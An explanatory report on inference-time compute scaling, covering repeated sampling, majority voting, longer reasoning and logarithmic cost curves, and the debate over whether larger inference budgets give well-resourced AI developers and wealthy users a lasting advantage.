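# Inference-time compute scaling: repeated sampling, majority voting, longer reasoning and the advantage of well-resourced developers

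## How a model can spend more computation on one question

Inference-time compute scaling, also called test-time scaling, means giving a trained language model more computation while it answers a question, without retraining or enlarging it, to get a better answer. The model either writes many answers, from which some rule picks one, or works longer on a single answer. Both methods cost money every time somebody uses them. A larger budget buys more computation, but how much of an advantage that gives is disputed.

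*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of spending more computation on one question to work from 2022 and 2023, which found that models do better at arithmetic when they write out intermediate steps, and when a program samples several solutions and combines them. Commercial interest grew after September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. A chart in the announcement showed o1's scores on a mathematics competition rising as the model used more computation per question.

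### What an answer costs

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or parts of words. *Understanding and counting tokens*, an OpenAI help page for customers, gives the rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. Developers usually charge by the token. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's most capable generally available model at $8 per million tokens that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. OpenAI bills a model's hidden reasoning as output, so a customer can pay for many pages of unseen text to get a one-line reply. When a customer asks for several candidate answers, OpenAI charges for all of them.

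Underneath the price is computation, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications. To produce one token, a model uses each of its parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) in roughly one multiplication and one addition. With N parameters that comes to about 2N FLOP. Training needs the same pass forwards through the model and then a pass backwards, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about 4N more. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) uses this standard split. For a model that reads T tokens in training, the total is the formula in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026):

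training compute ≈ 6 × N × T

inference compute ≈ 2 × N × (tokens processed in use)

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each 1,000-token answer then takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so the developer could serve 30 billion such answers before use had taken as much computation as training. If each answer is 100,000 tokens long, that number falls to 300 million. For a model of any size, use overtakes training in total computation once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on.

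These approximate formulas leave out the computation that relates each token to earlier tokens. That computation grows as the text gets longer, so the formulas underestimate the total for very long reasoning.

A developer can therefore improve results by spending more on training or on each use. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* concludes that developers should spend roughly similar amounts of compute on the two. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, compares this to an employer's choice between giving staff more years of training and giving them more time for each task. The analogy is imperfect because a larger model costs more to run on every task, whereas extra time can be limited to the tasks that need it. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Ord gives the example of spending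 1,000 times as much on a hard mathematics problem as on a simple, intuitive one.

### One problem, in parallel and in series

A model might be asked to find the smallest positive whole number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, 3 when divided by 5, and 2 when divided by 7. The answer is 23. Current models solve this easily, so this example assumes a weaker one that often makes mistakes.

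A program can use more computation in parallel by sending the model the same question several times, say ten. The model chooses its tokens partly at random, so the ten attempts differ. Suppose four give the answer 23, three give 38, two give 128 and one gives 53. A further step is then needed to reduce the ten answers to one.

Majority voting returns 23, the most common answer, although fewer than half the attempts reached it. A later section explains how the spread of wrong answers determines whether voting helps or selects a wrong one. Another way to choose an answer is to use a verifier, which is anything that judges whether an answer is right. A short program that carries out the three divisions rejects 38 and 53, because both leave the wrong remainder on division by 7. But it accepts 128, which passes all three tests and is wrong only because it isn't the smallest such number, something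 the program doesn't check. Hariri and colleagues warn that the more answers a model produces, the more chances an incomplete verifier has to accept a bad one. Another model can check answers when no program can. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) describes asking a second copy of the model to check the work, or using a separate scoring model to pick the best attempt.

Researchers also report coverage, the share of questions for which at least one attempt is right. The toy problem is covered if any of the ten attempts gives 23. Coverage is the accuracy a perfect verifier would achieve, so it can be far higher than the accuracy a user gets.

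The program can use more computation in series by letting one attempt run longer. The model might reach 128, test it, then subtract 3 × 5 × 7 = 105, which leaves all three remainders unchanged, and arrive at 23. Each step builds on the text already written. This intermediate text is called the chain of thought, and developers use reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models that write long ones. A model can also write a complete solution and then write a new one with the earlier attempt in its context. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) calls this method sequential sampling. An agent can also run programs, read the results and revise its work. On the toy problem, it could write a few lines of code that try 1, 2, 3 and so on until a number fits.

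Hariri and colleagues note that a model working serially can recover from misreading the question at the start only by correcting itself within the same attempt. Parallel attempts each start afresh, so a misreading in one does not carry over to the others.

The two methods can cost the same but differ in speed. Ten attempts of 1,000 tokens and one attempt of 10,000 tokens both cost 40 cents at Fable 5.2's output price. The ten attempts can run at the same time on different chips, while the long one takes about ten times as long as any of them. The long attempt can't be split up in this way because, according to an article in ACM Queue, a model in use produces one token at a time, each depending on those before it. Paying more shortens the wait only somewhat. Anthropic sells a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times faster at double the price.

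Developers combine these methods. Some programs search over partial answers, dropping weak beginnings and continuing promising ones. In February 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The model used the equivalent of 256 separate samples per question, each with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking, for a maximum of about 16 million tokens per question. A scoring model then chose among the samples. Anthropic now says that Fable 5.2 can work on an engineering problem for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents (copies of a model that each take a part of the job), which combines serial and parallel computation.

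Whether one long attempt or several shorter ones work better for the same total number of tokens depends on the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested this for the UK government's AI Security Institute on six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They compared one long attempt with ten attempts that each had a tenth of the tokens, and counted the ten as a success if any of them solved the task. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that the models answered without tools, using ten short attempts raised the average success rate from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems that the models worked on with programming tools, the rate rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts. That last result is uncertain because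 the study used only twelve FrontierMath problems.

The effect of splitting also depended on the total budget. Splitting began to help at about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only somewhere above 23 million on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. An attempt that runs out of tokens halfway through a repair is useless, however many others run alongside it. The comparison also overstates the benefit of splitting when nobody can tell which of the ten attempts is right. A figure of "ten million tokens per question" is therefore not very informative on its own, and Hariri and colleagues object to treating such budgets as interchangeable.

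### How to read a logarithmic compute axis

Charts of inference scaling nearly always put computation on a logarithmic axis, where each step to the right multiplies the amount by ten. One reason is that budgets can span a wide range. McFadyen and colleagues took 64,000 tokens as the typical published budget for Humanity's Last Exam and extended it to 5 million. On an ordinary axis, everything up to the typical budget would sit in the first 1.3% of the chart's width.

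The other reason is that the results often fall near a straight line on such an axis, at least for a stretch. That line is easy to misread. Suppose a model scores 40% when a user spends $1 per question, 50% at $10, 60% at $100 and 70% at $1,000. The chart shows steady progress. But the first ten-point gain cost an extra $9, the next $90 and the one after that $900. Each equal gain costs ten times more than the last. As a formula, with C for the computation spent:

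score = a + b × log₁₀(C)

where b is the number of points that a tenfold increase buys. Anthropic reported this logarithmic pattern for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on mathematics questions as the model wrote more thinking tokens. It appears in parallel sampling as well: once a model has solved the easy problems, according to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), each new one often takes exponentially more computation.

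Ord contrasts these charts with the familiar ones of Moore's law, where the vertical axis is logarithmic and a straight line hides exponential growth. In these charts the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so a straight line hides an exponential rise in cost. His example is the chart of OpenAI's o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The high-compute version of o3 scored far above o1, but it used more than 1,000 times the computation of the cheapest o1 setting and cost about $3,000 for a task that an untrained person would do for $3. Those prices date from around the start of 2025 and are not a guide to today's, but people still often overlook the rise in cost when they read such charts.

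Such a line must eventually bend, because a score can't exceed 100%. Over a wide enough range the curve is S-shaped, and Ord puts the nearly straight part between about 20% and 80%. The curve may also flatten at a much lower score. McFadyen and colleagues use the gain from the last doubling of the budget to calculate the slope at the end of each curve, in points per tenfold increase in budget. They call growth weak if it is below one point per tenfold increase, or 0.3 points per doubling. The shape of the curves is more useful for comparing two models than any single score. If the curve moves to the left, the same results can be had for less money. Ord considers a steeper slope or a higher plateau more impressive than a shift to the left.

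Along the straight line, the gap in results between two budgets depends only on their ratio. In the example above, a user with $10 trails a user with $100 by ten points, and a user with $100 trails one with $1,000 by the same ten points, even though the gap in dollars is ten times as large. Once the user with the larger budget reaches the plateau, the other can catch up.

### Whose advantage?

"Advantage" can refer to three separate gaps, and arguments about inference spending often slide between them.

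A well-resourced developer can outspend its rivals on both training a model and running it. One question is whether this keeps its systems ahead.

Users of the same model can also differ in how much they can spend. Ord writes in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) that before inference scaling, about a dollar a day bought everyone the same quality of AI assistance. He argues that this is no longer true, since OpenAI had begun charging ten times as much for access to the version that uses the most inference compute.

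A developer also has advantages over its customers. It pays the cost of running the chips, while customers pay the list price. It can use a model before releasing it, and it decides which abilities to sell. Anthropic, for example, passes many biology and cybersecurity questions from Fable 5.2 to less capable models, and it requires security teams to apply for access to the advanced cyber abilities of Mythos 5.2.

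The answer may differ for each gap. If a developer halves its price per token, rich and poor users of its model move the same distance along the logarithmic axis, so the gap between them does not change on the straight part of the curve. The same price cut leaves a rival developer worse off if its own costs have not fallen. If a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can download the model and run it without the developer's restrictions, but they must still pay for chips.

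The main disagreement is whether bigger inference budgets produce a lasting lead. Ord argues that when performance depends on spending at the time of use, those with more money get more capable AI. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that returns to computation diminish so strongly that even a company scaling exponentially faster than others will eventually have little advantage in capabilities. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) extends this argument to inference budgets, but leaves open what happens to the gap in economic returns, since these do not necessarily have a ceiling, while benchmark scores stop at 100%.

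## The case that inference spending favours the largest developers

Toby Ord argued in an essay published by Forethought in February 2025 that inference scaling favours people with more money. He revised the essay that October for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Other writers argue that the companies with the most chips reach new abilities first and can deploy a new model on the largest scale. Together, these claims make a stronger case that inference scaling favours the largest developers than Ord makes, since he thinks some of its effects would help smaller companies.

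### Paying once or paying every time

A developer pays for extra training once and every user benefits, but someone has to pay for extra inference on every question. Ord told the 80,000 Hours podcast that each time a developer substitutes inference for a tenfold increase in training, every use of the model becomes about ten times as expensive.

Two rules of thumb give nearly the same figure. The Forethought essay compares inference with pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text:

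effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Replacing a tenfold increase in pre-training compute therefore takes 1/0.7, or about 1.4, orders of magnitude more inference compute, which is a factor of 27. But Epoch AI puts the compute for a single inference at close to the square root of the training compute, so a model trained with ten times the compute would itself need about three times as much per use. Dividing 27 by the square root of ten shows that the smaller model would need about 8.5 times as much inference compute as the better-trained one. Both rules are rough, and a later section examines whether inference can replace training at all.

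Ord's argument applies if pre-training stalls, at about the level of GPT-4 in the essay and GPT-5 in the revision, and developers put most of their additional computation into serving users. He treats the use of inference to train the next model as a separate case. Ord wrote in the essay that inference scaling would lower the importance of open-weight models, but he softened this to "somewhat lower" in the revision.

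In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord imagined an AI system that would transform the economy but need 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4. If developers reached that level of capability by training, an hour of the system's work might cost a dollar. If they reached it by inference alone, an hour might cost $10,000, and hardly anyone would use it at first. As the price fell, more people could afford it, so they would get access roughly in order of wealth. Ord contrasted this with Andy Warhol's remark that the president drinks the same Coke as everybody else.

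He worries most about uses that never reach the market. A developer might use a million times the normal amount of inference on an important internal project, or its government might ask it to do so. One such project would use about as much computation as a million ordinary users. That is small compared with the original training run, so an outsider adding up the company's total computation might not notice it.

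It is less clear that selling expensive answers would make a developer richer. If a fifth of customers will pay ten times as much, the expensive tier brings in twice the revenue of the cheap one, but if fewer than a tenth will, it brings in less. Ord doesn't claim to know which is closer to the truth.

### Fewer copies, and weights that need chips

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated in 2024 that the chips needed to train a frontier model could afterwards run millions of copies of it. Ord calculates the effect of each task taking 100 times as much inference. The same chips could then run only a hundredth as many copies, so on its first day the model could do 1% as many tasks as an equally capable model that got its ability from training. The developer could instead run all the copies at a hundredth of the speed. Amodei estimated that such systems would work at 10 to 100 times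 human speed, so they would slow to between a tenth of human speed and human speed.

Ord presents this as a limit on how suddenly a new model could change the world. On its own it does not favour anyone, because it divides the number of copies everyone can run by the same factor. A developer with room for five million copies is left with 50,000, and a rival with room for 50,000 is left with 500, so the ratio stays at 100 to one. Small users are affected differently, because a university that could run 50 copies can no longer run even one at full speed.

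By the same reasoning, inference scaling makes a model's weights less valuable. A company that publishes its weights gives away the results of an enormous investment if nearly all the computation goes into training, but if most of it goes into use, the recipient gets a model that is expensive to run well. Ord calls this "bring your own compute" in the 80,000 Hours interview.

Anyone who stole a model would also have to pay for inference. If training stalls at the level of GPT-4, stealing the weights saves only the cost of training such a model, which the Forethought essay says was falling about fourfold a year. A thief who used the model on the scale of today's leading ones would spend far more on inference than the theft had saved. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, said in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that a model is just a file, and that whoever steals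 it can reduce or avoid the need for chips. That is true of the chips used for training, but the thief still needs chips to run the model.

Ord's argument also implies that higher running costs could weaken the largest developers' position as sellers of AI. Software costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, so a few companies tend to take the whole market. Ord told 80,000 Hours that AI might come to resemble the market for hammers, where most of the cost lies in making each one and the maker of the third-best hammer can still earn a living. In such a market, the profits might go to the companies that make scarce chips. Ord's reasoning therefore supports an advantage for users with money and chips more than one for the companies that train the best models. A large developer benefits mainly because it has more money and chips for running its models than other users do.

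### Where Ord limits the argument

The gains from extra inference differ greatly between tasks. Ord expects the largest gains on tasks with many steps and on tasks with objectively checkable answers, such as some mathematics and programming. He judges a task by whether a person would need methodical reasoning to do it and whether it would take them a long time. A rich customer may gain nothing by paying for more inference on a quick factual question.

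Even on suitable tasks, performance often stops improving after inference compute has grown by a few orders of magnitude. Ord says developers can raise these plateaus, but only with substantial research and engineering. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he explained that a model tends to become incoherent when its chain of thought grows ten times longer, unless the developer has trained it to stay on track. A user can therefore spend a large budget productively only on a model whose developer has done this work, which gives the leading developers some power even over wealthy customers.

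The most awkward exception is people who need only a few results. Someone with $10,000 and one question can spend as much on it as a company with $10 billion and a million questions can spend on each. Ord gives the example of a person seeking information that would help them get chemical or biological weapons. They don't need to serve millions of customers, and if extra inference improves the answer, more existing models become good enough. Ord calculates that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might, with 10,000 times the inference, perform like one trained with 10²⁷. The revised report added to its discussion of stolen weights the point that extra inference can help a small, dangerous user with a handful of tasks.

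### Why cheaper computation might not close the gap

As computation gets cheaper, many companies may soon be able to afford a result that only one can afford today. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a general model of why the leaders might still stay ahead. The model is about training, but its reasoning also applies to inference wherever a larger budget buys better performance.

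Pilz and colleagues start from the money that a developer invests, i. The price of hardware determines how many operations that money buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines how well a model trained with those operations performs:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h turns dollars into operations and f_a turns operations into performance. Both improve over time, and together they make up what the paper calls compute efficiency. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

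An improvement in efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, including for those who were already ahead. Both ideas come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), in which Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe applied them to the amount of data a system needs.

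To see the two effects together, suppose performance equals the base-10 logarithm of dollars times efficiency, and a valuable ability, "Capability X", appears at a performance of 10. Three developers keep their budgets fixed while efficiency rises.

| Efficiency compared with the start | Developer with $1 billion | Developer with $100 million | Developer with $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 9 | 8 | 7 |
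| 10× | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 100× | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| 1,000× | 12 | 11 | 10 |

Through the access effect, the price of Capability X falls from $1 billion to $100 million and then to $10 million. Meanwhile, through the performance effect, the richest developer's performance rises from 9 to 12. By the time the poorest developer has Capability X, the richest is two steps beyond it. The richest developer also had Capability X to itself for a while, which Pilz and colleagues note can amount to a temporary monopoly.

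The gap in the example stays constant because the budgets do. But according to Pilz and colleagues, AI companies' investments rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest ones. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4. Leading companies have also stopped publishing many of their technical advances, so their efficiency may improve faster than others'. When competitors compete for a fixed prize, as in financial trading or a lawsuit, even a tiny lead in performance can be worth a great deal.

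The weakest assumption is that each developer can use only the models it trains itself. Pilz and colleagues relax it, because people can pay to use a leading company's model or download one with open weights. They also accept that a ceiling on performance would let others catch up. If nothing above 10 were useful in the example, all three developers would be equal by the last row. They add that a company near such a ceiling could still use its larger stock of chips to run more copies of its model, or run them faster.

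### Turning a training fleet to use

The chips used to train a model can also run it, so a company that has just finished a large training run already owns or rents enough chips to run the model on a large scale. A rival that obtains an equally good model must first buy or rent the chips to do the same.

By the formulas in the previous section, the computation used to train a model is enough to run it on three times as many tokens as it was trained on. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens could therefore process 30 trillion. A copy working continuously at 10 tokens a second processes about 315 million tokens a year, so the same computation could run roughly 95,000 copies for a year. If the training run lasted three months, the chips used for it could run about 380,000 copies at once. This assumes that the chips are as efficient at running the model as at training it. They are often less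 efficient, because a model in use writes one token at a time.

Published estimates are much higher. Holden Karnofsky calculated on his blog, Cold Takes, that the computing power used to create the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. His estimate comes from a framework in which training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects the resources used to train a powerful model to be enough to run millions of instances, given the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. Fortune (2026) reported that he compared such a system to a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners.

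These estimates depend on how much inference each task requires. If every copy needs 100 times as many tokens to do the same work, the 380,000 copies do the work of 3,800. Ord's argument is therefore strongest when good answers require a lot of inference, which is also when a developer can run the fewest copies. A large developer can switch between the two approaches, using a few copies with a lot of inference each on a hard problem and many copies with little inference each on routine work.

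Larger developers may even get more than proportional returns on their compute. Epoch AI gives an example where doubling both training compute and inference compute quadruples total output. Doubling inference compute lets a developer run twice as many copies of the same model, and the extra training makes each unit of inference compute twice as productive. Developers pay for the training once, however many copies they run. Epoch AI warns that trading training for inference works well only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude, so the quadrupling can't continue indefinitely.

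Epoch AI found that in one recent year Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) applies the argument to whole countries. It predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but that this would matter less than people feared, because a country can have enough chips to train one good model and too few to deploy it widely. With about ten times China's computing capacity, the United States could employ about ten times as many "AI employees". In the ChinaTalk interview, Heim described how such a shortage compounds. A company that can serve one million users instead of ten million collects less data and earns less, so it can buy fewer chips for the next model. It also has fewer AI agents to help with its research.

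In the same conversation, Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, said that renting AI chips was reportedly cheaper in China than in the United States, which is hard to explain if Chinese companies were desperate for them. He mentioned weak demand as one possible explanation. Chips give an advantage only to those with enough valuable work to run on them, and ten times as many copies of a model produce ten times as much only if that work can be divided into separate tasks.

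### Consequences for security, export controls and politics

If the value of a model depends on running it at scale, governments have more reason to care who owns chips. Jordan Schneider, who hosted the ChinaTalk interview, concluded that inference scaling strengthens the case for American export controls on AI chips, and Heim agreed. Heim pointed out that the controls had come to cover high-bandwidth memory, which matters more for running models than for training them.

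Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a similar case in stronger terms. It describes the race for leadership in AI as largely a race for compute, both to train models and to run them, and cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies that these controls restrict, acknowledges that Chinese models are only some months behind American ones despite the difference in chips. It attributes this to loopholes in the controls and to distillation.

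Ord expects inference scaling to make export controls less effective. Training works best with all the chips in one place, but a company can spread inference over many smaller data centres that governments find harder to monitor. Chips can become harder to police in this way and still become more important to a country's strength.

Inference scaling might make model weights easier to steal but less useful to the thief. A model that relies on long reasoning can be smaller than an equally capable one that relies on training. Its weights would then make a smaller file, so limits on how much data may leave a data centre would protect them less. But a terrorist group that stole the weights would struggle to pay for much use of them, and if two countries held the same weights, the one with more chips and electricity would get more from them.

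In *The Politics of Inference Scaling*, Anton Leicht expects the story of a rich elite with private access to the best AI to be politically powerful, even if cheaper models turn out to be nearly as good. He is more hopeful than Ord about misuse, at least in the short term, because he expects criminals to depend on a few large services that can refuse them and that governments can regulate. This dependence also makes surveillance easier, and Leicht warns that governments may keep their new surveillance powers after those powers stop being useful.

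Leicht's argument about national independence follows Ord's point about weights. A European country could once plan to download free models and run them on modest hardware. If good results take large amounts of inference, it needs its own data centres, because a country can't stockpile computation. As Leicht puts it, "there are no strategic intelligence reserves". He nevertheless expects costs to fall far enough for powerful models to spread, so he treats concentrated access as temporary.

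### The argument as premises

The case depends on several separate claims, most of them empirical.

| Premise | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to valuable questions keep improving up to budgets that only the richest can afford | Empirical | Performance levels off at a budget many people can afford |
| Developers can't provide the same improvement more cheaply by training it into a model | Empirical | Larger or distilled models match long reasoning at a low running cost |
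| Users pay for extra inference every time, and a fixed set of chips then completes fewer tasks | Arithmetic, for given hardware and software | Nothing, while the hardware and software stay the same |
| A few developers will continue to have far more money and chips than others | Empirical | Rivals obtain similar amounts of compute |
| Prices won't fall so far that poorer users also reach the point where extra spending stops helping | Empirical | The cost of near-best performance drops faster than new uses for large budgets appear |
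| More copies of a model do proportionally more useful work | Empirical | Extra copies duplicate one another, or wait for people and equipment |
| A lead in performance or in the amount of work lasts long enough to matter | Partly empirical, partly a choice of what to count as an advantage | Rivals catch up before the leader has gained anything lasting |

Developers with more chips can get better answers by spending more on inference, but they lose this lead if extra inference soon stops helping. They could still get more work done, since a company with ten times the chips can run ten times as many copies of a model that everybody has. That advantage depends on there being enough useful work for the copies.

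Epoch AI disputes the premise about prices in a reply to Ord. It agrees that users pay for inference each time, but argues that the burden may not last because the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls rapidly. If so, poorer users could soon afford answers that are expensive today. The gap would remain, however, if richer users could spend the same savings on something better.

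## The case that inference spending narrows the gap

The opposing case is that those savings will buy richer users less and less. Each further improvement costs more than the last, while cheaper chips and better methods bring poorer users the same improvements later. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, by Gundlach and colleagues, makes this argument most fully. A "meek" model is one trained or run on a small budget. The paper is mostly about training but extends the argument to inference.

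### A leader against a $1,000 budget

The argument starts from a scaling law, a formula for how a model improves with training compute. The formula measures performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token of human text, so a lower loss is better:

L(C) = A × C^(−α) + L₀

Here C is training compute and L₀ is the loss no model can eliminate, because human text is partly unpredictable. The remainder, A × C^(−α), is the excess loss, which shrinks as compute grows. The paper takes A = 1,070, α = 0.155 and L₀ = 1.7 from earlier research. At the paper's rate of about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, $1,000 buys 10²⁰ FLOP and leaves an excess loss of 0.85. Spending ten times as much lowers it by 0.26. The next tenfold increase lowers it by 0.18, and the one after that by 0.12.

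Suppose two developers each start by spending $1,000 on a model. Every year, better hardware gives both of them 1.4 times as many operations per dollar and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective, so a fixed budget buys 3.92 times as much effective compute. One developer keeps spending $1,000 on each new model. The other, the leader, also raises its spending about 3.6-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. The compute used to train deep-learning models grew fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022, and dividing that by the 1.4-fold hardware gain gives the 3.6-fold growth in spending.

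After t years, with C₀ as the starting compute, the difference in loss is:

gap = A × (3.92^t × C₀)^(−α) − A × (14^t × C₀)^(−α)

| Years | Leader's budget | Excess loss, $1,000 model | Excess loss, leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 2 | $13,000 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 3.3 | $67,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 7 | $7.4 million | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
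| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

At first the leader's extra money buys large improvements. Later the leader has so little excess loss left to remove that the cheap model improves faster. By the tenth year the leader is spending about 340,000 times as much as its rival, but its advantage is less than half what it was at the peak.

Setting the rate of change of the gap to zero gives the time of the peak. With g_h for the yearly growth factor from hardware, g_alg for algorithms and g_i for investment:

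peak time = ln[ ln(g_h × g_alg × g_i) / ln(g_h × g_alg) ] / (α × ln g_i)

The numerator is the logarithm of 2.64/1.37, or about 0.66. With α = 0.155, the denominator is 0.155 × 1.27, or about 0.197, so the gap peaks after roughly 3.3 years. An older scaling law has α = 0.057, which moves the peak to about nine years (the paper's figure is about ten). The result is therefore sensitive to α, and researchers have disagreed about its value.

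The starting budget does not appear in the formula for how long the gap takes to peak, but it affects the date of the peak because that time is counted from when the budget was enough to train the best model in the world. Gundlach and colleagues put that starting point at 2017 for $1,000. For the $25,000 to $50,000 that GPT-2 cost in 2019, they predict a peak in the early to mid 2020s. A developer whose budget had stayed at GPT-4's reported $100 million since 2023 would be near its widest gap in 2026.

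Measured in years, however, the cheap model falls further and further behind the leader. *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up by the same group, describes it as following the leader's path at a slower speed. With the growth rates above, that speed is about 52% of the leader's, so after ten years the cheap model is as good as the leader was after 5.2, a delay of 4.8 years. The gap in loss closes only because each year of the leader's progress eventually lowers loss by so little.

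### Whether a small difference in loss matters

Few people care how well a model predicts text for its own sake, so Gundlach and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve relating loss to scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. The gap between the leader's scores and those of other developers starts small, becomes large and then closes. If a task requires several correct answers in a row, the leader keeps its advantage for longer. A model that gets 80% of single answers right gets five in a row right only 33% of the time, so improvements that hardly show on single questions still matter on long tasks.

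The paper also considers an ideal observer who sees the probability that each model gives to every token of a human text, and estimates how many tokens the observer needs to tell which model is better. If the observer may be wrong 5% of the time, that number is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss, which gives 13 tokens when the gap peaks and 30 after ten years. The models become harder to tell apart, but 30 tokens is only a sentence or two. A human reader would need far more text, so the two models might seem alike to most people long before they were equally good.

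### What a fixed price per token buys

Most people use models without training them, so the paper's second calculation considers a user who will pay only one cent per million tokens. As inference gets cheaper, this user can afford a larger model, because the cost of a token depends mainly on model size. Gundlach and colleagues assume that prices fall ninefold a year, the slowest of Epoch AI's estimates, and that the model the user can afford therefore grows ninefold in effective size each year.

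Under the scaling law that the paper uses, developers who train a larger model should also give it proportionally more text, so training compute grows with the square of model size. A ninefold increase in size therefore corresponds to 81 times the training compute. Algorithmic progress multiplies that by 2.8, so the user's effective compute grows about 227-fold each year, while the leader's grows 14-fold. A user whose affordable model was behind the best one by a factor of 1,000 in effective compute would catch up in about two and a half years. As the paper acknowledges, this calculation counts some algorithmic progress twice, so it underestimates how long catching up would take.

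The user can't overtake the leader, because nobody can run a model better than the best one that exists. The gap is therefore:

gap = the larger of (user's loss − leader's loss) and 0

The paper prints this subtraction the other way round, which would make the gap zero for as long as the user is behind.

The calculation treats inference as a single pass through a model of some size. It leaves out users who take a thousand samples from the best model or pay for it to reason for a week. Once the poorer user can afford the best model's price per token, the paper counts the two users as equal, even if one can buy a thousand times as many tokens. This is a serious omission because the argument that inference scaling favors the largest developers is mainly about how many tokens a user can afford for each task.

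For longer reasoning and repeated attempts, the paper makes a simpler assumption, that doubling training compute while halving inference compute leaves performance unchanged. If so, performance depends on the product of the two, and spending on inference has the same diminishing returns as spending on training. The assumption comes from Epoch AI, whose study found that developers can trade one for the other only over limited ranges that differ between tasks. In his essay for Forethought, Ord likewise gives his exchange rate only "on the current margins".

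Limits on how far inference can substitute for training could help either small users or large developers. If extra inference stops being useful early, the largest budgets are wasted, which favours small users. But small developers with weaker models then can't use longer reasoning to make up for having done less training. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found diminishing returns to inference in every half-year of model releases examined, and also found that models with more training scored higher at any inference budget. The diminishing returns support the meek-models argument for users of the same model, but the benefit of more training puts small developers at a disadvantage.

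### Scores at a fixed price

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether gaps have closed in practice by comparing the best model on the market with the best one costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens. They used scores from the website Artificial Analysis on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They found a "remarkable convergence", although they had expected expensive reasoning to keep the top models well ahead. *AI*, a 2026 research brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes these data as suggestive but still sparse.

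The choice of MMLU-Pro also favors this argument. Once the best models approach the maximum score, cheaper ones are bound to catch up, regardless of the gap on harder tasks. The paper acknowledges that convergence on a benchmark may reflect how narrow the benchmark is.

The evidence on training budgets is weaker. Without reliable figures for training compute, the paper uses the number of parameters as a stand-in, which ignores how much text a model was trained on and whether it learned from a larger one. It concludes that "the data looks inconclusive", though the gap seems to be constant or growing. For models with 7 billion parameters, its training formula predicts that the gap will peak around 2027, so a wide gap in 2025 would be consistent with the formula. But the formula did not predict that the largest gap in MMLU-Pro scores would come in 2023 and 2024.

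### Paying by the task

Inference also has a practical advantage for small users, who pay nothing in advance and can stop after one task, whereas anyone who trains a model must pay the whole cost before getting a single answer. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, an attempt that uses 10 million output tokens costs $400, whatever the size of the customer. Ord is right that users pay again for every answer, but paying per answer also lets them start without an upfront payment.

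Epoch AI gives the example of an AI that can build a perfect copy of the web interface for a complex economic model, at an initial price of $50,000. That is too much for casual use, but a small company could pay it once for a job worth more than that. The same company could never pay for the training run that produced the AI. If prices fall as quickly as Epoch AI expects, many more jobs would be worth paying for.

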